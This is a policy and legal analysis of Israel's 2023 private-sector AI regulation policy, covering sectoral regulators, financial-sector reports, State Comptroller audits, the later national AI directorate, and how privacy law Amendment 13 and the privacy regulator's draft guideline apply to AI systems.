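# Israel's 2023 policy on AI regulation and ethics

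## What the policy says and how it was made

Israel published its first policy on regulating artificial intelligence (AI) in the private sector in December 2023. The Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology produced it with the Economic Law Department of the Ministry of Justice, under the English title "Responsible Innovation: Israel's Policy on Artificial Intelligence Regulation and Ethics". The policy paper is addressed to regulators that already supervise particular industries, such as the Ministry of Health or the banking supervisor at the Bank of Israel. It gives them guidelines for deciding whether AI in their industry needs new rules and, if so, what kind. It creates no new legal duties for companies that build or use AI.

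The policy does not cover the government's own use of AI. In its English summary, *Israel's Policy on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the ministry acknowledges that parts of the policy could apply to public bodies but leaves those bodies to a separate policy. *Israel's New AI Policy*, by the Israel Tech Policy Institute, calls this a significant gap because AI in public services may have far-reaching consequences. The policy also excludes military use, because it concerns the private sector and because the ministry's mandate did not alter the Ministry of Defense's powers.

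A horizontal law is a single statute that governs AI in all sectors, as privacy law applies to both banks and hospitals. Under sectoral regulation, each field's regulator makes the rules for AI in that field, so the banking supervisor would oversee a credit-scoring model and the health ministry a diagnostic system. Soft law covers non-binding tools: ethical principles, voluntary standards, regulators' recommendations, and self-regulation, in which an industry writes its own rules with or without outside supervision.

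Responsible innovation, the fourth, is the policy's guiding idea that supporting innovation and protecting people reinforce each other. In 2022 the minister described it as a balance between protecting the individual and promoting the technology, which implies that more of one means less of the other. The ministry's final policy instead calls the two goals "synergistic and mutually complementary". This is more optimistic, but a regulator choosing between a stricter and a looser rule will probably find that the 2022 wording better describes the work.

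### From Resolution 212 to publication

The policy began as one item in a government programme for the high-tech industry. On 1 August 2021, *Government Resolution No. 212* (2021) put Israel's minister of innovation in charge of national AI policy. The mandate covered regulation, data policy, ethics, civil international cooperation and the use of AI in the civil public sector. The government told the minister to take account of internationally accepted principles, such as the 2019 AI principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. An inter-ministerial team had 180 days to submit recommendations.

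Minister Orit Farkash-Hacohen launched a national AI programme in July 2022, but the ministry did not publish it until January 2023, according to the State Comptroller of Israel (2024). In between, on 30 October 2022, she signed the ministry's draft policy, *מדיניות רגולציה ואתיקה בתחום הבינה המלאכותית בישראל* (2022) ("Policy on Regulation and Ethics in the Field of Artificial Intelligence in Israel"), and invited comments from academia, industry, civil society and the wider public. The draft consists of a three-page list of principles, explanatory notes, and a professional annex of more than a hundred pages on Israeli law, foreign models and the problems that AI raises. In the notes, the ministry admitted that Israel, despite its reputation in high-tech, lagged well behind in government infrastructure and regulation for AI, partly because it had never had an orderly policy.

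The sources give different dates for this draft's release. The English summary, which calls it a White Paper, gives 17 November 2022. Amir Cahane, who wrote an English analysis of the draft, gives 30 October, which is the date on both the minister's letter and the document itself. The most likely explanation is a delay between signing and formal publication.

A new government continued the work on 24 February 2023 with *Reinforcement of the technological leadership of the State of Israel* (2023), generally known as Resolution 173, which noted that the inter-ministerial team had finished. Section 3 directed the ministry to set up a knowledge and coordination center for AI, with the Economic Law Department of the Ministry of Justice advising it on legal matters. The resolution also authorised up to NIS 500 million for AI research, industry and public-sector projects from 2023 to 2026, on top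 of the roughly NIS 550 million in Resolution 212. Neither resolution earmarked any of this money for the center.

Minister Ofir Akunis endorsed the paper on 13 December 2023, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counts it as Israel's official AI policy from that date. The ministry announced it on 17 December. In the announcement, which the science news site Hayadan carried as *Israel adopts international principles for innovation and responsible use of artificial intelligence*, Akunis said he intended to seek a government decision that would adopt the policy and direct regulators to follow it. The government had not yet approved such a decision when the Israel Tech Policy Institute wrote its primer. The policy therefore had only one minister's authority behind it, though many of the regulators it addresses answer to other ministers.

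### The seven challenges

The policy's analysis centers on a list of seven problems that AI creates in the private sector. The ministry called them "challenges" so that regulators would consider risks and benefits together. The list is the same in the 2022 draft and the final version.

- **Discrimination.** A system may learn bias from its training data, or infer group membership from something apparently neutral. A postal code, for instance, can stand in for ethnicity or income. Automation then repeats the result at scale.
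- **Human oversight.** Harmful decisions and system errors may go unnoticed if no person takes part in the decision.
- **Explainability.** Often nobody can extract from a machine-learning model, in terms a person can follow, the reasons for its output. This is the "black box" problem.
- **Disclosure.** People may not know that they are talking to a machine, or that one helped decide their case, and the firm that operates it may prefer to keep quiet.
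- **Safety.** Under the fuller heading of reliability, robustness, security and safety, the ministry groups technical faults with deliberate manipulation of a system or its data. It expects developers to have their own reasons to prevent both, and sees a case for regulation mainly where those reasons fall short, for example where the harm lands on outsiders.
- **Accountability.** Liability law presumes a human agent. When a system acts autonomously and unpredictably, it becomes unclear who should answer for the damage, and whether the standard should be negligence or some form of strict liability.
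- **Privacy.** Developers want large quantities of data, including personal information that someone originally collected for another purpose, and want to keep it for longer than privacy principles allow.

The ministry, for example, weighs the benefits of human oversight against its drawbacks. A person reviewing an AI system's decisions can catch errors, and the 2022 drafters added that human involvement makes a decision more legitimate and less harmful to the dignity of the person affected. But AI is useful largely because it automates, so a general duty of oversight would remove much of the benefit. The drafters also doubted that oversight always works, because the human may contribute nothing or make the outcome worse. The ministry therefore rejects a blanket requirement and asks when a human should be involved and how to divide the work so that the person and the system each do what they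 are better at.

Explainability lets people detect and contest arbitrary or mistaken decisions, which supports public trust. However, it is technically difficult and expensive, and it can expose trade secrets. The annex to the 2022 draft, drawing on OECD work, adds that more accurate systems are sometimes harder to explain, in which case requiring an explanation may reduce accuracy. The ministry again leaves the regulator to decide which situations call for an explanation and how detailed it should be. For example, the policy gives a bank supervisor a list of considerations for deciding whether a refused loan applicant is owed reasons, but it sets no threshold.

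Contract, tort, consumer protection and privacy law already address some of the challenges, as do sectoral rules on medical diagnosis, vehicle safety, banking and insurance, and the ministry did not assume that each challenge needs a new rule. In its view, legislators and regulators may have to step in where existing law does not address the technology's effects or leads to a socially undesirable result.

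### The six ethical principles

Alongside the challenges, and six regulatory principles on how to make rules, the policy contains six ethical principles for those who develop, use or regulate AI:

1. **Growth, sustainable development and Israeli leadership in innovation.** Trustworthy AI should serve as a means to all of these, and to social well-being.
2. **Human-centric AI.** Development and use should respect the rule of law, fundamental rights and public interests, in particular human dignity and privacy.
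3. **Equality and non-discrimination.** Those involved should consider the risk of bias against individuals or groups, and also AI's potential to promote equality.
4. **Transparency and explainability.** People should, in appropriate cases, learn that AI is involved and receive an explanation.
5. **Reliability, robustness, security and safety.** Developers and operators should take suitable measures against safety and cyber risks throughout a system's life, following accepted professional standards of risk management.
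6. **Accountability.** Developers, operators and users should answer for the proper functioning of their systems and for carrying out the other principles.

The ministry adapted these principles from the OECD AI Principles, as Resolution 212 had suggested. The drafters knew of dozens of other lists from companies, governments and civil society, but preferred the OECD's because developed countries with different legal systems had negotiated it together, so it could serve as a common denominator internationally. The most visible local adjustment is the mention of Israeli leadership. The Israel Tech Policy Institute remarks that principles of this kind set goals more than they express ethics. In a smaller change, the final text added a clause about AI's potential to promote equality to the 2022 draft's equality principle, which had covered the need for equality and diversity and the risk of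 bias. The new clause brings the weighing of risks and benefits from the policy's discussion of challenges into the principles.

Under the final policy, the principles do not bind regulators or organizations, "nor should they constitute a tool for legal interpretation". With the second disclaimer, the ministry also rejects indirect legal force, which the principles could acquire if a court used them to interpret an existing duty and decided, say, that a careful company would have explained its system's decisions. The draft was more detailed, stating that the principles do not oblige any private or public actor to do or refrain from anything, and do not replace existing law. They are intended to give officials and companies a shared vocabulary, and a regulator who wants to make one of them binding has to write it into a rule under powers it already holds.

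### What changed between the draft and the final text

The law firm AYR, in *A final version has been published of the Israeli Government's document* (2023), told its clients that the final version kept the draft's principles "with concrete and important additions". The full policy, which the OECD lists as *עקרונות, מדיניות, רגולציה ואתיקה בתחום הבינה המלאכותית 2023* ("Principles, Policy, Regulation and Ethics in the Field of Artificial Intelligence 2023"), exists only in Hebrew. The official English version summarises mainly the chapter of recommendations. A phrase that is new in the summary is therefore better evidence of a change than a phrase missing from it, which may have been cut only for length.

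In the draft's first principle, Farkash-Hacohen wrote that there is no room at this stage for horizontal legislation specific to AI, since many countries proceed without it and the technology is young. According to a closing note, this policy may change as the field matures and its implications become clear.

The annex shows that the drafters saw a real case for a general AI statute, because the basic problems of AI are similar in every industry and separate rule-making can produce gaps, contradictions and uncertainty. They still decided against one for three reasons. Uses of AI differ so much that a general law would have to deal with them one by one anyway. Legislation is slow and may lock in an answer to an outdated problem. The government also still needed a better factual and professional basis for regulating at all, which is the only one of these reasons that clearly weakens with time.

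The final text moves the preference into the principle on empowering sectoral regulators and softens it. The ministry now favours sectoral regulation over "broad horizontal legislation", and the text says that the need for horizontal legislation "should be assessed periodically" as experience accumulates, including for challenges that several sectors share. The annex to the draft had already called for periodic review because the technology moves so fast, and had proposed that a forum of regulators regularly discuss the policy's recommendations. The final version applies the review expressly to horizontal legislation, and the ministry's announcement gave a steering committee the job of periodically examining whether changes are needed. This partly meets Cahane's objection that the draft neglected the groundwork for a future AI law. But the summary doesn't specify how often the review should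 happen or how to judge whether legislation is needed, so a very light review would satisfy it.

**Transparency.** Under the draft, anyone who develops or uses AI should take into account "the need to inform" those who encounter it or are affected by it, and the need to explain its decision or how it operated. How much they should inform and explain depends on the system's influence, the consequences for the person and the available technology. The final version is more specific. People should learn when they are interacting with an AI system and when one is being used to make recommendations or decisions involving them, and they should receive an understandable explanation of the result.

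For a rejected loan applicant this is an improvement, at least on paper. The draft asked the lender to consider the applicant's need for information, while the final text sets out what the applicant should get. But the final text is also more qualified. The whole principle now applies "to the extent possible and in appropriate cases", and intellectual property is now a relevant factor. A lender that buys its scoring model from a vendor could cite the vendor's trade secrets as a reason to explain less. The draft's annex, by contrast, urges producers of AI to inform the organisations that deploy it, so that those organisations can meet their duties to the people affected.

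Farkash-Hacohen proposed a government "knowledge and coordination hub" inside the innovation ministry and under the minister's responsibility, with help from the Ministry of Justice. It would advise regulators, help them map uses of AI, run consultation forums and keep the policy up to date. The government then ordered the hub's creation in Resolution 173. Ten months later, the final policy recommended an AI Policy Coordination Center, filling in the design of the body the government had already ordered.

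The final policy expanded the center's design, describing an inter-agency body of civil servants that also monitors how the policy is carried out and leads Israel's representation in international forums on AI rules. A steering committee oversees it, chaired by a senior official of the innovation ministry and with members from the justice and finance ministries, the Regulatory Authority, the Privacy Protection Authority, the National Digital Agency and the Innovation Authority. The ministry also asked for a sufficient budget. The center did not gain authority over the regulators it coordinates, and IAPP points out that it can neither make substantial decisions nor enforce them. Calcalist's *Prime Minister's Office seeks control over public sector AI* reported a proposal to amend section 3 of Resolution 173 and take the planned center away from the ministry, though The Jerusalem Post describes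 it as working inside the ministry.

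## How a regulator applies the policy, and what regulators have done

The Coordination Center has no power to give orders, so the policy takes effect only where a regulator decides to act on it. Israel's Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology wrote six principles for regulators to apply. Together with the ministry's other recommendations, they suggest a fairly clear order of work, though the ministry did not arrange them as a procedure. The example used here is a banking supervisor worried about automated credit scoring.

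### The regulator's task in order

The ministry asks regulators to start by taking "immediate measures" to map, with the Center's help, how the firms they supervise use AI and what risks follow. This request falls under the first principle, empowering sector-specific regulators, which has each regulator decide whether rules are necessary based on the concrete needs of its field. The English summary sets no deadline for the mapping, no common questionnaire and no duty to publish the results, so a bank supervisor could satisfy the request with a detailed survey of every bank or with a few meetings.

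The regulator then considers whether existing law already covers the harm, since under the first principle, regulators should also fit any new rule to their sector's existing rules. If a scoring model turns down applicants from certain neighbourhoods, the regulator may already be able to act under consumer protection law, privacy law or banking rules. If not, the ministry leaves the regulator to decide whether the result is undesirable enough to justify stepping in.

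The Ministry of Justice took this approach to copyright in December 2022, when it issued an opinion on whether developers could train machine-learning models on copyrighted works without permission. The ministry concluded that Israel's existing fair-use rules generally allow it, so no new statute was needed. A court could still disagree, but developers got an answer much sooner than they would have through legislation.

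If existing law leaves a gap, the regulator follows the third principle, a risk-based approach, and weighs the risks of each use against its benefits and the steps the firm already takes to reduce those risks. A chatbot that gives out branch opening hours and a model that refuses mortgages may run on the same technology but still warrant very different rules. The regulator should also direct firms to manage these risks themselves. But the summary doesn't list high-risk uses or set a level of risk at which a rule becomes necessary, so a banking regulator and an insurance regulator could classify similar systems differently.

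The supervisor then picks the lightest tool that works. Under the fifth principle, soft regulation, regulators should favour "enabling regulation" where possible and consider soft-law tools. They can still issue binding rules, but the ministry does not explain when they should, for instance how many wrongly refused borrowers would justify replacing guidance with a rule.

Under the fourth principle, incremental development and regulatory experimentation, a regulator should test an approach on a small scale before adopting a permanent rule. The ministry recommends pilot projects and regulatory sandboxes. The regulator chooses what to test and for how long, but it may need legal power to relax its own rules during the trial, which a policy paper cannot grant.

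The sixth principle, multistakeholder cooperation, covers consultation with industry, academia, civil society and the general public, with an emphasis on very small to medium-sized businesses. However, the ministry asks for this only "as necessary in the circumstances", so the supervisor can choose whom to consult. Consultation would probably take place during all the earlier steps, because banks and their customers know things about credit scoring that the supervisor does not.

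Finally, the supervisor checks the result against what other Israeli regulators and foreign governments are doing. The first principle covers coordination within Israel. Under the second, international interoperability, regulation should be consistent with the approach of leading countries and international organisations "to the extent possible". The second principle gives limited guidance while leading countries disagree, as the EU and the United Kingdom do about whether to have a general AI law.

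A regulator could go through this whole process in good faith and legitimately conclude that it should do nothing. Unless regulators publish their mappings, outsiders would struggle to distinguish that regulator from one that never started.

### The Center, the forums and the risk tool

The ministry designed the Coordination Center to make this work easier. Besides advising regulators, the Center would reduce overlaps between agencies, lead cross-sector work, advise the government on AI regulation, and publish information and tools for regulators and companies.

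The ministry also proposed two forums. One would bring regulators together with experts in technology, policy and law, so they could learn from each other and keep their rules consistent. The other would let industry, academia and civil society point out gaps in the policy and suggest remedies.

The Center would also lead work on a risk management tool, a shared framework and vocabulary for describing what can go wrong with a use of AI and what a firm has done about it. A company that sells the same model to banks and insurers could then assess it once, in terms that both the banking and insurance regulators understand. This is arguably the most useful proposal, because it would limit the inconsistency that arises when each regulator assesses risk in its own way.

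Part of this structure now exists. In July 2025 the ministry issued a call for sandbox proposals in the name of its Center for AI Regulation and Policy, evidently the Coordination Center under a slightly different name. The call also describes a working inter-ministerial forum of about 150 senior officials who lead AI policy and regulation in some 60 ministries and government bodies. It does not mention the public forum or a finished risk tool, and gives no budget for the Center itself.

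### The 2025 call for sandboxes

The ministry describes a sandbox as an arrangement in which a regulator gives companies individual advice and sometimes relief from existing rules for a limited period. Companies can develop or introduce a new technology, and the regulator can see how it performs before writing permanent rules. Officials already had two guides, a legal one published by the Ministry of Justice in December 2024 and a practical one published by the Regulatory Authority in January 2025.

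The call of 8 July 2025 offered up to NIS 1 million in total, with roughly NIS 100,000 to 300,000 for each winning proposal, enough for three to ten projects. The total is at most 0.2% of Resolution 173's NIS 500 million ceiling. The ministry suggested spending the grants on expenses such as expert opinions, technical support or a project manager, and winners would also get professional and legal help. A ministry that wanted to run a large trial would have to find most of the money itself.

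Only government bodies could apply, so a company that wanted a sandbox had to persuade its regulator to apply. The ministry excluded the Ministry of Defense, the police and government hospitals, though a hospital could take part in a sandbox that a ministry ran. Applicants had to show that they could advise companies on how their rules apply to AI and, if the trial required it, that they had the power to relax those rules. They also had to explain how they would handle risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

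The selection criteria gave significant priority to fields where the technology is relatively mature and many Israeli companies already work. This makes sense for a programme meant to remove barriers to AI, but it may lead to fewer sandboxes for the uses regulators understand least.

Proposals were due by 16 October 2025, and the ministry expected to name the winners on 30 October. Each winner then had six months to invite companies to take part, or until the end of April 2026 if the ministry kept to that timetable. After a year, each winner had to report to the steering committee on what it had learned. The committee could move money away from projects that fell behind. The reports should provide some of the first evidence on whether the policy's experimental approach works.

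### Finance, the fullest case

Financial regulators have taken these steps further than anyone else, and they started before the policy was final. According to CTech's *The future of AI in finance*, an inter-ministerial team on AI in finance was set up at the end of 2022. Its members came from the justice and finance ministries, the Bank of Israel's banking supervision department, the Israel Securities Authority, the Competition Authority, and the Capital Market, Insurance and Savings Authority.

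The team published an interim report in late 2024. It took comments until 15 December, according to *Call For Public Comment*, a client notice from the law firm Barnea Lande. *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial Sector* (OECD, 2025) summarises the report and lists it as non-binding. The team proposed rules proportionate to risk, sandboxes, better access to anonymised data, and human oversight in critical processes. It also worried about problems that no single bank can solve, such as many institutions relying on the same outside AI provider.

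The final report followed in December 2025, three years after the team began work. Gornitzky, another law firm, dates it to 23 December in a client update, but the regulators said in their joint statement that it came out on a Wednesday, which would be the 24th. Gornitzky calls the report the first comprehensive policy paper of its kind in Israel and thinks regulators outside finance may follow its conclusions.

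**Scope and high-risk systems.** The team defines an AI system as a computer-based system with some degree of autonomy that produces content, predictions, recommendations or decisions which may affect investors, customers or the supervised firm's own activity. Gornitzky points out that many computer systems would fit this description. Most of the limit on scope therefore has to come from the recommendation to concentrate on high-risk systems. Slides on the final report identify three areas for separate treatment: bank credit, insurance underwriting, and investment advice with portfolio management.

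To address the black box problem, the team would require financial firms to explain how an AI system works, but not necessarily to explain each decision. Firms would also have to tell customers that they use AI. If a bank used a model to refuse someone a loan, it would have to disclose that it used the model and describe in general how the model works, but it might not have to say why it refused that applicant. The policy's transparency principle goes further, at least in appropriate cases, because it refers to an understandable explanation of the decision itself. The team's version is easier for banks to comply with, but an applicant who suspects a mistake needs the specific reason to challenge the refusal.

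**Human involvement.** Barnea Jaffa Lande's *AI Use in the Financial Sector* summarises the recommendation as human oversight "where necessary". This is close to the policy's position that regulators should not require human involvement in every decision. A bank would still want to know whether refusing a mortgage requires human oversight.

**Liability.** The policy only raises the question of who is responsible when an autonomous system causes harm. The team answers it by placing responsibility on the financial firm that operates the system. This should make it harder for a bank to blame the vendor that built its scoring model, and it gives the bank a reason to question the vendor closely before signing a contract.

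The team also recommends internal governance of AI, measures against bias, and new laws against financial fraud and disinformation. A sectoral approach can therefore still lead to legislation. Barnea Jaffa Lande describes the report as removing regulatory barriers that exist only in Israel, in line with the policy's principle of international interoperability.

The recommendations are not binding until a regulator with the relevant powers adopts them, and there is little public sign of that so far. The clearest follow-up is in the Bank of Israel's *שימוש ב-AI* ("Use of AI"), a box in its survey of the banking system for 2025, which describes Israeli banks' use of AI in 2024 and 2025 as the first signs of experimentation. The Bank's supervisors concluded that it was time to examine whether banks have AI governance in place, because they expect much wider use in the coming years. This fits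 the incremental approach, and good governance is probably easier to build before banks depend on these systems than afterwards. However, a borrower who is refused a loan cannot rely on an examination of governance.

### What the State Comptroller found

The national picture is less favourable than the one in finance. The State Comptroller, who audits the government, reviewed national preparedness for AI between June 2023 and March 2024 and published the results in November 2024. The main finding on regulation was that the government had still not approved the principles that the innovation and justice ministries had drawn up. The Comptroller also judged Israel to be behind the EU, which already had legislation regulating AI by level of risk, and warned that the absence of regulation carries its own risks.

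The comparison with the EU is the weaker of the two criticisms, since the ministry had chosen not to pass an EU-style law and the Comptroller did not insist on one. The audit recommends that the two ministries update the principles, submit them to the government for approval, and then examine either European-style legislation or sectoral regulation like that in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The Comptroller considers one of these forms of regulation necessary to protect the country and its citizens from misuse. The objection is therefore mainly to the lack of follow-through, and it would also apply to a horizontal law that was not enforced.

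The audit also found that, after the change of government, the innovation ministry narrowed its AI work to specific topics and did not lead the field nationally, although the government had given it that job. No other body had overall responsibility. By the end of 2023, the government had used only about 40% of the first phase of its AI budget, NIS 220 million out of some NIS 550 million. But the Comptroller praised the ministry for setting up its knowledge hub on regulation and ethics.

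A later survey by the Comptroller, published in June 2026, covers the public sector, which the policy leaves out. It reports answers from 70 bodies, including ministries, municipalities and government hospitals, as of December 2025. Only 18% of those that answered the question had adopted a strategy or policy for using AI, and another 56% were working on one. Among bodies that use chatbots or other automated systems to answer the public, 39% said they did not tell people in advance that they were dealing with a machine. These results suggest that the separate policy for government use is overdue, though they do not measure how private companies behave.

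### Who leads now

In April 2025 the innovation ministry's 2023 policy still guided the government on AI regulation. The Israel Innovation Authority's *National Program for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stated that Israel's regulatory framework would follow the policy's approach, and it planned sandboxes in heavily regulated fields with high financial potential. The program covered 2021 to 2026, brought together the work of several ministries and agencies, and had a budget of about NIS 1 billion at that point.

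In September 2025, the government passed Decision 3375, which created the National AI Directorate in the Prime Minister's Office to coordinate government work on AI. This responded to the Comptroller's complaint that nobody was in charge. Erez Askal, a reserve brigadier general who had commanded a military intelligence unit, became the directorate's head.

On 16 June 2026 the government approved a national programme that the Directorate had prepared. According to Israel National News's *Govt. approves National Artificial Intelligence Program* (2026), the programme sets a goal of 100,000 AI processors and provides for a national quantum computer, training, a labour market strategy and a National Artificial Intelligence Institute. The fields in the news site's summary include infrastructure, research, the public service and international collaboration, but not the regulation of private companies.

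The programme's resources are also uncertain. The Jerusalem Post's August 2026 analysis, *From supercomputers to quantum tech, Israel's AI strategy remains fragmented*, found no itemised budget. An earlier plan by Jacob Nagel, who had advised on the Directorate before Askal's appointment, envisaged NIS 25 billion over five years. The Directorate's new staff came from the Ministry of Defense, the Prime Minister's Office and the finance ministry's accounting division, which are more obvious places to find people who can buy computing power than people who can write consumer protections.

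The Directorate's creation and the 2026 programme moved leadership on investment and national strategy to the Prime Minister's Office, but neither appears to have changed the 2023 policy or its guidance to regulators. It is less clear who would now revise that guidance. The innovation ministry was running the Center in July 2025, but Calcalist reported a proposal to take the Center away from the ministry, which suggests that the Prime Minister's Office was also interested in this work.

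The 2026 election has added to the uncertainty. Askal was still Israel's AI chief in November, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel faces sovereignty threat from foreign AI control, AI chief warns*. On 9 November, i24NEWS's *Israel’s AI chief* (2026) reported the launch of the new institute. The institute is to work on nine national challenges, including health and education, and complete five missions within a year.

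Gadi Eisenkot told the president on 6 December that he had formed a government, but he still had to win a confidence vote in the Knesset, Israel's parliament (Globes, *Eisenkot tells President Herzog he has formed a gov't*, 2026). On 1 December, the news site IsraelInfo published a list of the main ministers that named nobody for innovation or AI, but the list was incomplete and one of the coalition parties has since split. The next innovation minister will inherit a policy that rests on a predecessor's endorsement, and could probably revise it without the Knesset's approval.

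## What privacy law requires of a company using AI

The 2023 policy creates no new duties for companies, but a company whose AI handles personal information already has duties under the Privacy Protection Law of 1981. The law covers anyone in business or government who collects, uses or processes such information. It has its own regulator, the Privacy Protection Authority in the Ministry of Justice, which can fine those who break it. This makes the law the main binding one for AI across sectors, although it doesn't cover systems that use no personal information, such as a model that looks for cracks in machine parts.

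### What Amendment 13 changed

The Knesset approved Amendment 13 on 5 August 2024, and it took effect on 14 August 2025. In its guide, *תיקון מס' 13 לחוק הגנת הפרטיות* (2025) ("Amendment No. 13 to the Privacy Protection Law"), the Authority calls it the most comprehensive update since 1981.

The old law protected information on a list of subjects, such as a person's health, finances, opinions and beliefs. The new definition of personal information covers any data about a person who could be identified with reasonable effort. A stricter category, "information of special sensitivity", includes health, genetic and biometric data, criminal records, political opinions, salary and financial activity. It also includes personality assessments, such as those of intelligence or ability to function at work. A system that scores job applicants could therefore create sensitive information about them even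 if they supplied none.

The organisation that decides why it processes the data is the "controller", and an outside firm that processes the data on its behalf is a "holder". If a lender sends customer records to a vendor's scoring model, the lender is usually the controller and the vendor the holder.

The most important new rule for AI developers is probably in section 8, which forbids a controller from processing information that was illegally created, obtained or collected. A developer that buys training data now has to ask where it came from. The law excuses a buyer who neither knew nor should have known of the supplier's breach, but only until the buyer learns of it or should have learned of it. Minor breaches are also exempt.

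A company that asks people for information must tell them why it wants the information, who else will receive it and why, and whether they have a legal duty to provide it. Amendment 13 added a requirement to tell them the consequences of refusing, and that they have the right to see the information and ask for corrections.

Many organisations must now appoint a data protection officer, who advises management, monitors compliance and handles requests from the public. The duty covers public bodies, larger data traders, and companies whose main business involves monitoring people or processing sensitive information on a large scale. Banks, insurers, hospitals and health funds always need one. An outside contractor can do the job, but the Authority thinks the head of information security usually can't, because the two roles may conflict.

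Before the amendment, organisations had to register almost every database. The duty now covers mainly public bodies and businesses that collect information on at least 10,000 people in order to pass it on. A company with sensitive information on more than 100,000 people must instead notify the Authority within 30 days.

The Authority can inspect a company without suspecting it of anything. If it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, it can open an inquiry, ask a court for a search order and impose a fine. It can also ask a court to order a company to stop processing a database or delete information from it, which could harm an AI developer more than a fine would if the database holds its training data.

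People can also sue, and courts may award up to NIS 10,000 without proof of harm for breaches of certain duties, including the duties to give notice and to let people see their data. Amendment 13 also extended the time limit for new privacy claims from two years to the general limit of seven.

### A worked example: a lender with 200,000 customers

Suppose a lender holds the salaries and payment histories of 200,000 customers and uses AI to score them. It has gone more than 18 months without a security risk assessment or a penetration test, in which a tester tries to break into the system. Or-Hof, in *Israel marks a new era in privacy law*, puts the maximum fine for such failures at NIS 320,000 per violation. Or-Hof is a privacy lawyer who took part in the Knesset committee's hearings on the amendment.

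1. Salary and financial activity count as information of special sensitivity, so the lender has a large sensitive database. It must carry out both the assessment and the test at least every 18 months.
2. If the lender missed only one of them, the fine could reach NIS 320,000.
3. If it missed both and the Authority treated them as separate violations, the maximum would be 2 × 320,000 = NIS 640,000.

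The NIS 320,000 is the maximum fine for each violation, and the Authority can reduce a fine in circumstances that the law specifies. The total comes to NIS 3.20 per customer, which a lender of this size could probably absorb. According to Or-Hof, fines for other breaches can reach millions of shekels, with multipliers for large databases and sensitive data, and breaches of the special rules on European data may bring fines per person. With 200,000 people in the database, a fine of even NIS 1 per person would come to NIS 200,000.

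Lawsuits may be a bigger risk than the fine. If the lender also collected the data without the required notice, 64 customers who each won the maximum of NIS 10,000 would cost it as much as the fine. Both the Authority's guide and the Library of Congress' *Israel*, a summary of the amendment, give that maximum. Or-Hof gives NIS 100,000, which probably refers to the law's separate remedy for an infringement of privacy itself.

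### The draft guideline, step by step

The Authority explained how it applies the law to AI in a draft guideline dated 28 April 2025, *תחולת הוראות חוק הגנת הפרטיות על מערכות בינה מלאכותית* ("Application of the Privacy Protection Law to Artificial Intelligence Systems"). The law firm EBN's *Draft Guidance from the Israeli Privacy Protection Authority* (2025) calls it the first official guidance of its kind from an Israeli regulator. The public had until 5 June to comment, according to Gornitzky's *Privacy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025). The Authority does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026, so the draft remains the best available guide to its thinking.

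**Legal basis and consent.** A company needs a legal basis for every stage at which its processing infringes privacy, including training and everyday use. This is usually informed consent, which means the person had the information they reasonably needed to decide. The Authority also treats a model's inferences about a particular person as personal information. If the lender's model predicts that a customer will soon lose her job, the law protects that prediction even though she never told the lender about her job.

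A company that lacks consent might rely on one of the law's defences, such as good faith or public interest. The Authority would expect a stronger case from a company whose AI system poses a high risk to privacy.

Besides the statutory notice, the Authority wants the company to tell people what types of data the system may use and where they come from, how the system works, and what risks each use carries, including use for training the algorithm. The company must also disclose that a person is dealing with a bot if this could materially affect their consent. If the use is complex or outside what the person would reasonably expect, the explanation should be clearer and the consent more explicit, for instance through a separate opt-in. A lender that wanted to train a general-purpose model on old loan applications would probably need such an opt-in.

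Scraping is the automated collection of data from websites. The Authority considers scraping personal information for AI without informed consent an unlawful infringement of privacy. Someone who posts about themselves online may have consented to some further uses, if the site's terms don't restrict the data to another purpose and the person hasn't limited who can see the post. But the Authority would not usually infer consent to training a complex AI system. A developer could not, for example, take names and photographs from a social network to train facial recognition. Consent is even harder to infer when somebody else posted the information.

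The Authority also requires social networks, dating sites and online marketplaces to take suitable steps to prevent unlawful scraping, and to report it immediately as a serious security incident.

A privacy impact assessment studies how a system will affect the people whose data it processes, ideally before the system goes into use. The company identifies the risks, compares alternatives and plans how to reduce the harm. The Authority acknowledges that Israeli law does not generally require an assessment, but recommends it as the best way to check and prove compliance, especially for high-risk AI. It also suggests that the data protection officer could coordinate the company's work on AI, and expects boards of companies with risky data processing to treat AI as a material issue.

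Employees can leak personal information by pasting it into a chatbot, so the Authority asks companies to set an internal policy on which outside AI tools employees may use, who may use them and for what, who approves the use, and which kinds of personal information they may enter. Employees should turn off the use of their prompts to train AI models and keep the storage period as short as possible. The company should also teach employees about the risks.

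An attacker may be able to extract personal information from a trained model, or work out whether a particular person's data was used to train it. The Authority wants companies to cover these attacks in their risk assessments and penetration tests, watch for them, and report serious ones immediately. The 2017 security regulations also require companies to check every year whether they hold more data than they need, even if they don't use AI.

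**Access and correction.** People can ask a company to show them the information it holds about them, and to correct or delete it if it is wrong, incomplete, unclear or out of date. If a model keeps producing the same false information and there is no other way to stop it, the company may have to correct the algorithm itself. The Authority plans to emphasise these rights in its enforcement. They protect a rejected loan applicant more strongly than the 2023 policy's transparency principle does, because she can sue a lender that refuses her access to her data. Even with all her data, she may not learn why the lender turned her down.

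### Does the guideline go further than the law?

In a letter of 3 August, about two months after the published deadline for comments, Rachel Aridor Hershkovitz and Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler of the Israel Democracy Institute (2025), a research institute, agreed that AI needs privacy regulation. But they accused the Authority of trying to change the rules without the legislation this would require.

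The Institute's case is strongest on what companies must tell people. The Knesset had just rewritten section 11, which governs this notice, without requiring companies to disclose how the system works, the risks of processing or the presence of a bot. The Authority based these additional requirements on its own 2022 paper and a February 2025 draft opinion on consent. The Institute argues that a recent statute should prevail over a regulator's older interpretation. This is persuasive if section 11 is the only source of the duty. But the Authority also relies on the separate requirement of informed consent, and a person could reasonably need to know about serious risks before agreeing to them. The longer list is therefore easier to defend when a company relies on consent.

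The Institute also objects that the draft does not distinguish between training, the finished model and the system built around it, which use data differently. The law's database rules apply to personal information in a database, but a trained model may be only a mathematical representation of patterns. The Institute disputes the Authority's statement that nobody doubts the law covers a system's inferences. The Authority's position is stronger for a prediction attached to a named customer than for the model's internal parameters, which may or may not contain recoverable information about anyone.

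The disagreement over scraping is partly about consequences. The Institute reads the draft as abolishing implied consent, and says the Knesset committee discussed scraping several times but never agreed to this interpretation. Developers might respond by leaving Israeli data out of global models, which could make those models less accurate for Israelis or biased against them. The rule could also strengthen the social networks' exclusive control over their users' data. These are real drawbacks, but they are a better argument for a new exception in the law than for the claim that people who post holiday photographs have agreed to AI training.

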